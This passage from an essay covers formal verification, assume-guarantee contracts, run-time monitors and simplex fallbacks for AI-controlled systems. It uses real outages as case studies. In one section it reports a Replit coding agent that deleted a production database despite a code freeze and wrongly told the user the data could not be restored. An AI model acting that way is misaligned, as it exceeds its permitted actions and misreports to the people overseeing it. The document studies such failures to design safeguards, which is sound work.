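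This reply works for faults of the kind in the thought experiment, provided the owners of old servers replace them. It helps less with the missed dialysis. If the protocol requires only "a valid time", the hospital's program and the transport company's program both satisfy it, and each could be proved correct. Whoever writes the protocol has to think of time zones before any proof can cover them. Proofs also depend on how the prover models the programming language. Some analyses of C programs assume that memory errors never occur, so their conclusions don't cover attacks that overwrite memory.

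In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build formally verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. One of his reasons is that people who built only tools for this purpose, and no generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors.

### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

People rather than AI agents made the changes behind the CrowdStrike, Optus and Telstra outages described below. The cases are still relevant to AI agents because an interface-level invariant applies to an output regardless of who or what produced it.

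CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Between full releases, the company sends out small configuration files with new patterns to look for. On 19 July 2024 it sent one called Channel File 291, which crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure, which took four steps:

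1. The file belonged to a new type with 21 fields, meant to detect attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs communicate with one another.
2. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the file. It assumed that the software on customers' computers would supply 21 values to compare with the 21 fields.
3. That software supplied only 20.
4. The part that does the comparing, the Content Interpreter, tried to read a 21st value. It read past the end of the list, and the computer crashed.

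The mismatch had existed since the new type was introduced. It had caused no trouble because the earlier files, and the file CrowdStrike used for testing, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed to read the value. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* quotes the company's explanation that the error therefore got through release testing, stress testing and several successful deployments. Channel File 291, however, required a specific value in that field.

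If the machine is the system that issues these files, the validator was checking an interface specification, and its check depended on the domain assumption that the software supplies 21 values. CrowdStrike had written that software and could have tested the assumption by counting the values, but the first finding in the analysis is that nobody had validated the number of fields.

Two invariants would have stopped the crash. The first is that the software on customers' computers must never read past the end of a list. Programmers have known that rule for decades, and some programming languages enforce it automatically. The second is that no file may use a field that the installed software doesn't fill. Writing the second rule required knowing that the software might supply fewer values than the file had fields, but engineers routinely check for this when two programs share a format. They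 could have written both rules beforehand without mentioning hospitals or airports, so CrowdStrike is the best of these cases for interface-level invariants.

A staged rollout would also have helped, even without either rule. The crash was immediate and obvious, so a first stage of 1% of computers would have revealed it at about 1% of the damage. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), added automated tests for all existing file types. Rollback was much less useful, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts may never download the corrected file. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

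CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that no attacker could have exploited the bug. The harm came from the company's own authorised update, so a rule that considered only attackers would have missed the danger.

A study in JAMA Network Open by researchers at the University of California San Diego traced the effects to hospitals. Digital Health Insights reports that 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, or 34%, had a detectable disruption. The researchers counted 1,098 disrupted services. Of these, 239 were services that patients use or that directly affect their care, 169 supported hospital operations, and 58 supported research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The other 632 were outside these groups. These counts show that a configuration file interrupted care-related systems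 on a large scale, but they don't measure how many patients waited longer or became sicker as a result.

### Optus: the calls that did not move

On 18 September 2025, most emergency calls failed in part of the Australian telecommunications company Optus's network for almost 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that about 75% of more than 600 calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed. The Optus board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes the review at length and criticises it.

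Engineers from Nokia, an Optus contractor, were upgrading 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades succeeded. Before the sixteenth, a network engineer who had doubts about the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution, so that it would carry no calls during the work. Ordinary calls moved to other equipment automatically, but emergency calls did not, and nobody had diverted them. In the previous six upgrades of this kind, engineers had left the equipment in service.

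The first 15 upgrades amounted to a long staged rollout. They provided good evidence about upgrading a firewall that stays in service, but none about isolating one.

Optus also had measurements that might have triggered a rollback. *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*, from iTnews, reports that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said nothing looked abnormal after the change, but that the company did not specifically monitor emergency calls. A count of all failed calls can hide failed emergency calls. Suppose a region makes two million calls a day, 200 of them to emergency services, and 1% of calls normally fail. If 150 emergency calls also fail, the number of failures rises from 20,000 to 20,150 and the failure rate from 1% to 1.0075%, which is too small a change to set off any sensible alarm. Schott found that Optus's limited monitoring of Triple Zero calls combined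 the whole country, so it could not identify a failure in one region. Two other alerts did go off during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers took one for a side effect of the work. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the other was related, and nobody investigated further.

Several rules might have prevented the failed calls or shortened the outage.

| Rule | Effect on 18 September | Could someone have written it beforehand? |
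|---|---|---|
| Carry out only a procedure that reviewers have approved | None, because three reviewers had approved this one | Yes, and reviewers were already checking procedures |
| Never isolate a firewall until other equipment carries all its traffic, including emergency calls | Prevents the failures | Yes, if the author knew that emergency calls do not move by themselves |
| Undo the change if the share of all calls that fail rises noticeably | None, because emergency calls are too few | Yes |
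| Undo the change if emergency calls from any region start to fail | Cuts the outage short | Yes, but Optus did not collect the figures it needs |

The second rule is the best of the four because it prevents the harm and a program can check it from a log of network changes. Schott counted the missing diversion among ten mistakes, and RNZ (2025) reports that Optus also gave Nokia incorrect instructions, so at least some people in the two companies should have known that isolation requires diversion. The phrase "including emergency calls" is harder to write, because the rule's author had to know that the network handles emergency calls differently. A check of total traffic would have shown calls moving to other equipment as expected.

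How much the engineers knew is unclear. Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers followed the chosen procedure exactly, and that the review never explains why they chose it. The blog goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved departing from a process, since some engineers skipped planning meetings. But the engineers did follow the procedure at the decisive step, so a checker that compared the night's work with the approved plan would have found no violation.

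As a safeguard, a mobile phone should switch to any other network in range when the caller's own network can't carry an emergency call. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that this may take 40 to 60 seconds for many calls. Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long. According to TelSoc, Optus has begun testing phones with the University of Technology Sydney, starting with Apple and Samsung models. Schott called for an industry-wide investigation.

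Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reports two deaths related to unconnected calls. Early accounts linked four deaths to the outage, and some later ones still do. Network logs cannot show whether the people who died would have survived if their calls had connected.

Australian law avoids that question by defining the duty closer to the interface. In July 2026 the country's communications regulator took Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its obligations to give callers access to the emergency service and carry their calls to the right termination point (ACMA, 2026). At up to $250,000 per breach, the penalties could exceed $250 million. The duty still concerns the world outside any one software change, but a regulator can judge compliance from call records without deciding who would have lived if their calls had gone through.

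### Safety settings that cut people off

A setting that protects one group of callers can endanger another. Optus let emergency calls try to connect for up to 600 seconds, then cut the limit to 10 seconds after regulators raised concerns about Google's Pixel 6A phones, some of which could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call. Other carriers allow 150 to 600 seconds. Schott found that the short limit was the only significant difference between Optus's handling of Triple Zero calls and that of other Australian networks, and Surfing Complexity counts it as a contributor to the outage. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit. A verifier could have proved either "the timer never exceeds 10 seconds" or "the timer is never below 150 seconds", but the choice between them depends on which phones people carry and what software those phones run.

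Optus's previous large outage, in November 2023, also affected emergency calls, and the company paid more than $12 million in penalties over them. The outage began when a safety preset in Optus's routers was triggered, according to iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*. The preset was an interface-level invariant, and it worked. The routers disconnected themselves, which protects a router from overload but leaves its users without a network.

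An outage at Optus's rival Telstra on 8 July 2026 was more predictable. Mobile networks need accurate time, and Telstra distributes it from dedicated servers. During routine maintenance, one server's clock reset to 2009, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage*, or to 2006, according to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week*. The TelSoc article says an undocumented configuration change and a missed software update caused the reset. As the wrong date spread, parts of the network rejected phones that tried to connect. At its peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions on Telstra's mobile network, according to Critical Comms' *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards*. Trains and electronic payments also failed.

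A rule that rejected any time more than an hour away from the previous one, unless a person approved it, could have stopped the wrong date from spreading. Anyone who works with clocks could have written this rule, and Telstra had a specific reason to, because the server's vendor had repeatedly warned it about the bug. The rule should not just forbid clocks from going backwards, because engineers then could not restore the right date if a faulty server had sent out the year 2030.

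Telstra limited the consequences of the outage better than it prevented the fault. Vicki Brady, the chief executive, told a Senate inquiry that 59,321 Triple Zero calls connected during the outage and 611 met an error, about 1% of the total. She said in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady* that each failed call automatically started a check on the caller's welfare, and that Telstra knew of no life-threatening outcomes. Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage* (2026) reports that the later independent investigation found eight more failed calls. A welfare check works even if nobody predicted the cause of the failure, but only if the network detects the failed call.

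### An AI agent with access to live data

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, instructing it to change nothing without his permission. The database held real records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes without making any.

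The code freeze was also a rule, but it existed only as an instruction to the model. Separating development from production enforces a rule outside the model, as a gateway for tool calls does, so no command the agent issues during development can reach the production database. That would have prevented the deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it. Someone could have written this rule beforehand, because software teams kept development and production apart long before AI agents existed. But Replit's product had made it easy to build software without a team that knew to do this.

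Separating development from production protects live data only while the agent is developing. Deployment means changing the production system, so an agent that deploys its own work needs some access to it. Suppose such an agent finds a column in a company's database that no program has read for three weeks, and deletes it to save space. The type checks and tests pass, and a week of staged rollout produces no errors. The column held the overtime hours that a separate payroll program reads on the last day of each month. A rule requiring a backup before any deletion would let the company recover the column, but the staff would still be paid late, and some might miss their rent.

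## Stating and monitoring assumptions about the world

The agent that deleted the overtime column assumed that a column unread for three weeks has no readers, and nobody had written that assumption down. If somebody had, and had made the payroll team responsible for it, a one-line rule ("ask the payroll team before deleting a column") would have protected the staff without anyone having to model the payroll program.

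This suggests a middle position in which the checker reads only the trace, the safety argument lists every assumption it needs about the world, and each assumption has an owner who monitors it. Listing the assumptions deserves effort because Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider assumptions about a system's environment to be often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole engineering job.

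### A contract for a pump

Engineers write such assumptions down in an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G). A specifies the conditions assumed of a component's surroundings, and G specifies how the component must behave while those conditions hold. *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* (2022) defines A as a set of input signals and G as a set of pairs of input and output signals. A component satisfies the contract if every input in A, paired with the resulting output, is in G. The contract does not restrict what the component does with inputs outside A. For example, a program that divides x by y under the assumption that y is never zero may do anything when y is zero.

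Suppose a pump fills a water tank in the roof of a hospital, above a room full of electrical equipment. The tank is 300 centimetres deep. A controller receives the water level once a minute and can send the pump "start" or "stop". The controller's contract might read as follows.

*Assume:*

1. An accurate reading arrives every minute.
2. The running pump raises the level by at most 4 cm a minute.
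3. The pump stops within two minutes of a "stop" command.
4. Nothing else adds water to the tank.

*Guarantee:* the tank never overflows.

To meet the contract, the controller sends "stop" whenever a reading is 280 cm or more, and does not send "start" again until a reading is below 200 cm. In the worst case, one reading is just under 280 cm and the next is 284 cm. The controller then sends "stop", and the pump adds at most 8 cm before it stops, so the level never exceeds 292 cm, which leaves 8 cm to spare. In Jackson and Zave's reference model, the four assumptions are W, the rule is S, and the guarantee is R. A checker can use the log of readings and commands to test whether the controller followed the rule, without the figures for the pump.

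### Chaining contracts

The controller's designer cannot make the pump stop in two minutes, but other people can promise that it will.

| Party | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | Somebody services the pump every year | The pump adds at most 4 cm a minute and stops within two minutes |
| Maintenance firm | It can enter the pump room every January | It services the pump every year |
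| Building manager | Nothing | The firm can enter the pump room every January |

Each party's guarantee is the assumption of the party above it, and the pump maker's guarantee supplies the controller's second and third assumptions.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give the general rule, in work that ARIA helped to fund. They treat each component as a box with inputs and outputs, and the assembled system as a larger box around them. If α stands for an assumption and γ for a guarantee, the assembly is sound when

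γ(inner) ∧ α(outer) ⇒ α(inner)

γ(inner) ⇒ γ(outer)

Every assumption of an inner box must follow from the guarantees of the inner boxes together with the assumptions of the whole system. The guarantees of the inner boxes must also imply the guarantees of the whole system. Any assumption that no inner box guarantees therefore becomes an assumption of the whole system.

This reasoning can look circular, because the controller's commands depend on the water level and the level depends on the commands. The certificate for a single component shows why it isn't. Let s be the component's state, i its input, u(s, i) its next state and v(s) its output, and let φ(s) mean that the state is safe. The component must satisfy

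φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

If the current state is safe and the input is acceptable, the next state is also safe. A safe state also produces an output that meets the guarantee, and that output depends only on the current state. The guarantees at each step therefore establish the assumptions at that step, which establish safety at the next. The argument is an induction over time, like Lamport's proofs of invariants, so it is not circular.

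Margins need separate care. Capucci and Myers also treat systems that should return to equilibrium after a disturbance. For these systems, each connection uses up some *slack*, the amounts used add up along a chain, and the proof works only if enough slack is left. The tank has 8 cm of slack. Suppose the maintenance firm fits a valve that makes the pump take three minutes to stop, so the level can reach 296 cm. The building manager also buys a stronger pump that adds 6 cm a minute, which by itself would allow 298 cm. Each change is safe on its own, but together they allow 304 cm, and the tank overflows. The Spanish grid had no slack between its voltage limit and the level at which some generators could disconnect.

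### Assumptions without an owner

No party in the table promised that only the pump would add water to the tank. Suppose a plumber, asked to save water, connects a rain pipe from the roof to the tank. He breaks no contract, but in the next storm the tank overflows with the pump off, and the log shows that the controller followed its rule. Similarly, the Ohio line ratings in 2003 assumed that trees were kept clear of the lines, but no industry standard covered tree clearance.

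An owner can be someone who makes the assumption true or someone who only watches it. A utility can promise to cut trees. Nobody can promise wind, but somebody can measure it and lower the ratings on a still day. For the tank, the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump adds at most 4 cm a minute | Pump maker | The level rises faster than that | Stop the pump |
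| The pump stops within two minutes | Maintenance firm | The level still rises three minutes after "stop" | Cut the pump's power |
| Nothing else adds water | Building manager | The level rises while the pump is off | Open the drain |

All three signs appear in readings the controller already receives. The permit rule for line 7 can't be monitored this way, because the program's log doesn't change when a worker climbs back up for a spanner. The rule's owner would have to check in person or by phone.

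### Over-approximation

Nobody needs an exact model of the pump to prove that the tank won't overflow. The contract allows any rise up to 4 cm a minute, including patterns that no real pump would produce. A model that permits everything the real system can do, and more besides, is an *over-approximation*. The proof with such a model takes three steps:

1. Choose a set M of behaviours that contains every behaviour of the real system.
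2. Prove that every behaviour in M is safe.
3. Conclude that the real system is safe, since its behaviours are all in M.

Failure at step 2 doesn't show that the real system is dangerous, because the unsafe behaviour may be one that never occurs.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model assign each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against every behaviour in the set. This avoids having to predict what a particular driver or repair worker will do.

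A wide model reduces performance. If the designer allows for a pump that adds 10 cm a minute, the controller must send "stop" at 270 cm, and the hospital loses 10 cm of storage. A model can even be so wide that no useful command is allowed, as happened with line 7. Engineers can sometimes avoid these problems by changing the world. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track or on rails, so that it doesn't share its route with other vehicles and pedestrians.

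### Run-time monitoring

The proof depends on the assumption in step 1 that M contains every real behaviour, and run-time monitoring tests this assumption while the system operates. Before each command takes effect, the model predicts a range for the next observation. If the actual observation falls outside that range, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as stopping the pump.

If the readings are accurate, a single rise of 6 cm in a minute proves the pump model wrong, but even a thousand rises of 3 cm can't prove it right. If the designer raises the model's limit to 10 cm a minute to make the proof more robust, a 6 cm rise no longer triggers an alarm, although it may be the first sign of a fault. It therefore makes sense to use a higher limit for the proof and a lower one for warnings.

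An alarm needs a planned response. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which applies operations research to AI systems, recommends a graded one. Crossing a hard limit restricts the system's actions, and repeated crossings return it to a conservative policy. If a high-risk state persists, a person must approve any action before the system commits to it. The signals can include near misses and the number of times a limit has constrained the system's choices. For a dispatch program, counting how often each line runs at its rating would show which ratings the program relies on most, and so which lines to inspect first.

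Monitoring protects people only if the warning leaves time to act before the harm occurs. The Harding–Chamberlin line in Ohio was at 44% of its emergency rating when it tripped, so a comparison of predicted and measured current could have looked normal until the line touched a tree.

### The simplex architecture

A fallback works only if the system can still recover from its current state. The *simplex architecture* builds this condition into every decision. It pairs an advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, with a simple, verified baseline controller. The advanced controller could be an AI program that runs a hospital's pump and tries to fill the tank while electricity is cheap.

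1. Engineers write the baseline controller. For the tank, it just sends "stop".
2. They work out the *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller keeps the system safe under every behaviour the model allows. The pump may add 8 cm after a "stop", so every level up to 292 cm is recoverable.
3. Before each command from the AI program, a switch checks that the system will still be recoverable at the next step. Another minute of pumping adds up to 4 cm, so the switch allows it at readings up to 288 cm.
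4. If the check fails, the switch hands control to the baseline controller.

The tank can be safe at a given moment without being recoverable. At 296 cm it hasn't overflowed, but the level could still reach 304 cm after a "stop" sent at that moment. The switch therefore keeps the level in a narrower range than safety requires at any one moment. Because of this restriction, nobody has to prove that the AI program would keep the tank safe by itself over the coming year. At each step, the program only has to leave the tank in a state from which the baseline controller can keep it safe. This is a much weaker requirement, and the switch can enforce it without inspecting the program's internals.

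In harder problems it isn't obvious how far ahead the switch should look. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several horizons on a driving benchmark. Checks that looked one or two steps ahead reacted too late. Longer horizons rejected acceptable plans more often, from 1% with one step to 8% with four and 11% with six. Four steps gave the best balance between reacting in time and keeping acceptable plans.

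The architecture fails when no baseline controller can undo a mistake. If line 7 is energized while a man is on it, no later command can help him, and restoring an old booking program does not retract wrong pick-up times that have already been sent. Recovery may also be too slow. In Spain, operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and less than half a minute passed between the first large trip and the loss of the last link to France.

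The baseline controller must also not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the pump ignores "stop", a baseline controller that sends "stop" is useless, and the hospital needs a separate switch that cuts the power. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers in nuclear plants: a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in to keep the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

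### The error budget

The bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives a rough idea of how good the assumptions would have to be. Here ε is the largest chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, and n is the number of steps. For a program that issues a schedule every five minutes, n is 105,120 over a year.

| Chance of a model error at each step | Guaranteed chance that the property holds all year |
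|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% |

These are lower bounds. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator should expect about ten model errors a year. Most of them may do no harm, but the proof does not show this.

Records alone can hardly establish an error rate of 1 in 10 million. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, if nothing else is known about a system, n hours without a failure give it about a 50% chance of another n hours without one. By the same reasoning, an operator would need about 99 years of clean records to be 99% sure that the next year will be clean. Fewer records are needed when there are other good reasons to trust the system. If engineers are already 95% confident that it has no faults, n clean hours make another 10n likely. For a power line, such reasons could come from the physics of sagging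 conductors and from people who have walked the route.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a one-day certificate has a 97% chance of holding. Over 365 consecutive certificates, the chance that all of them hold falls back to 0.003%, unless each renewal includes a new check of the state of the world.

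A monitor reduces risk by catching the model's errors before they matter. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps and the monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 errors in time, an uncaught error occurs once in 10 million steps. Over a year of about 100,000 steps, the chance of having no uncaught errors rises to 99%.

### Errors that come together

This calculation assumes that the limit ε holds at every step, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose the model is wrong at 1 step in 10,000 on average, but the errors come in spells of 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days. A spell then begins about once in 95 years, and the chance of a year without one is about 99% rather than 0.003%.

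Clustering has two disadvantages that this figure does not show. We can learn almost nothing from decades of clean records about a spell of errors that comes once a century. When one does come, a margin that would absorb one bad decision has to absorb a thousand. Errors can also cluster across equipment. FirstEnergy used the same fairly high wind speed to rate many of its lines, so on a still afternoon the ratings were too high for many lines at once.

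The same problem affects the safeguards. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive, because there is no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent and some situations are hard for every safeguard. Joint failure is more likely when safeguards share parts. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that a model that predicts outcomes and also chooses or scores actions can fail in both roles at once, because the roles share data and internal representations. If the same AI system supplies the schedule, the model that approves it and the monitor that watches it, the factor of 1,000 in the last calculation may be close to 1.

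### Whether a guarantee needs a monitor

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of formal verification mentioned earlier, thinks this combination undermines the claim of a guarantee. He calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He also thinks it laughable to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. And he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but today's general AI systems when arguing that it is important.

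Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, defends using both a guarantee and a monitor. She agrees that a guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but she says the model only has to contain no false claims. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" is enough if the specification needs no more. A monitor adds protection in case that claim is false. She also argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit.

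Ammann is right about the logic. The proof establishes that W and S together imply R, and the monitor checks W, which the proof assumes. Monitoring the proved step would be pointless except to catch hardware faults, but W needs monitoring because no proof about a pump can show that a plumber will leave the tank alone.

Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument about the word "guarantee". If the model errs once in 10,000 steps, the proof alone gives almost no assurance about a whole year. Nearly all of the 99% comes from the monitor, whose own reliability rests on testing. A hospital that heard only the word "guaranteed" would be badly misinformed. Whether over-approximations are useful depends on the domain. Ammann says that the approach suits electrical grids but is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless large numbers average out their differences. By that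 reasoning, it would work better for limits on line loads, and perhaps on total traffic on a main road, than for a rule about one repair crew.

### Can learned models detect their own errors?

A monitor that compares predictions with observations raises an alarm only after something has gone wrong. A learned world model could provide an earlier warning if its uncertainty score were high whenever its prediction was unreliable. In recent experiments on simulated robots and in mazes, the common methods for estimating this uncertainty did badly.

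One such method trains several predictors and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four simulated control tasks, with a widely used kind of world model predicting 50 steps ahead without new observations. When the starting state was unfamiliar, disagreement began high but soon fell to its normal level, while the real error kept growing. The predictions had drifted back towards situations common in the training data, where the predictors agreed. The predictions also overestimated how well things would go.

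Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, opened a sealed door in a maze after training and tested whether each uncertainty score was higher in the new room than in the old ones. On one of the four world models they tested, all eleven existing methods scored below 0.5, the level expected by chance, so they rated the new room as more familiar than the rest of the maze. Wen and colleagues trained the model to track how much experience supports each prediction, separately from how definite the prediction is. Their measure scored between 0.77 and 0.96, and in another test it gave a warning before each of 20 falls by a simulated walker. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) also reports success with a video model trained to estimate its own confidence. Designers can therefore avoid this weakness, but they have to train the model to do so.

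Avoiding uncertainty may not make a system safer, even when the uncertainty is measured well. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested planners that steered a simulated robot through an arena full of obstacles. When the planner avoided actions with uncertain outcomes, collisions rose from 26% to 34% of runs, because predictable places were not necessarily safe. Collisions occurred in 1% of runs when the planner used the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, and in 14% when it used a predictor trained on past collisions. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the danger has sharp boundaries. A power grid with hidden trees and lines that trip seems to fit that description.

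False alarms are the other difficulty. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8–9% of successful runs, but in 19–37% when several conditions changed together, which is when operators most need to trust it. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 1,562 robot runs and simulated what would have happened with and without an intervention at many points in each. Some monitors that scored well on detecting failures did more harm than good once the analysis included the effects of false alarms and badly timed interventions.

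None of these experiments involved a grid, a road network or a software release, and symbolic systems pose a problem that the maze did not. The new room in the maze looked different from inside, so a good enough measure could detect it. When a tree grows under a power line, the line's rating in the dispatch program's table stays the same, as does every other record the program reads, so a world model that measures how familiar its inputs are would detect nothing unfamiliar. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes marking parts of the world as uncertified until the system has collected enough data about them. In his example, a warehouse robot finds a short cut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts that it has never encountered use the same route. Applied to the grid, a line's rating would lose its certificate if the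 last inspection was too long ago, even if the numbers looked normal.
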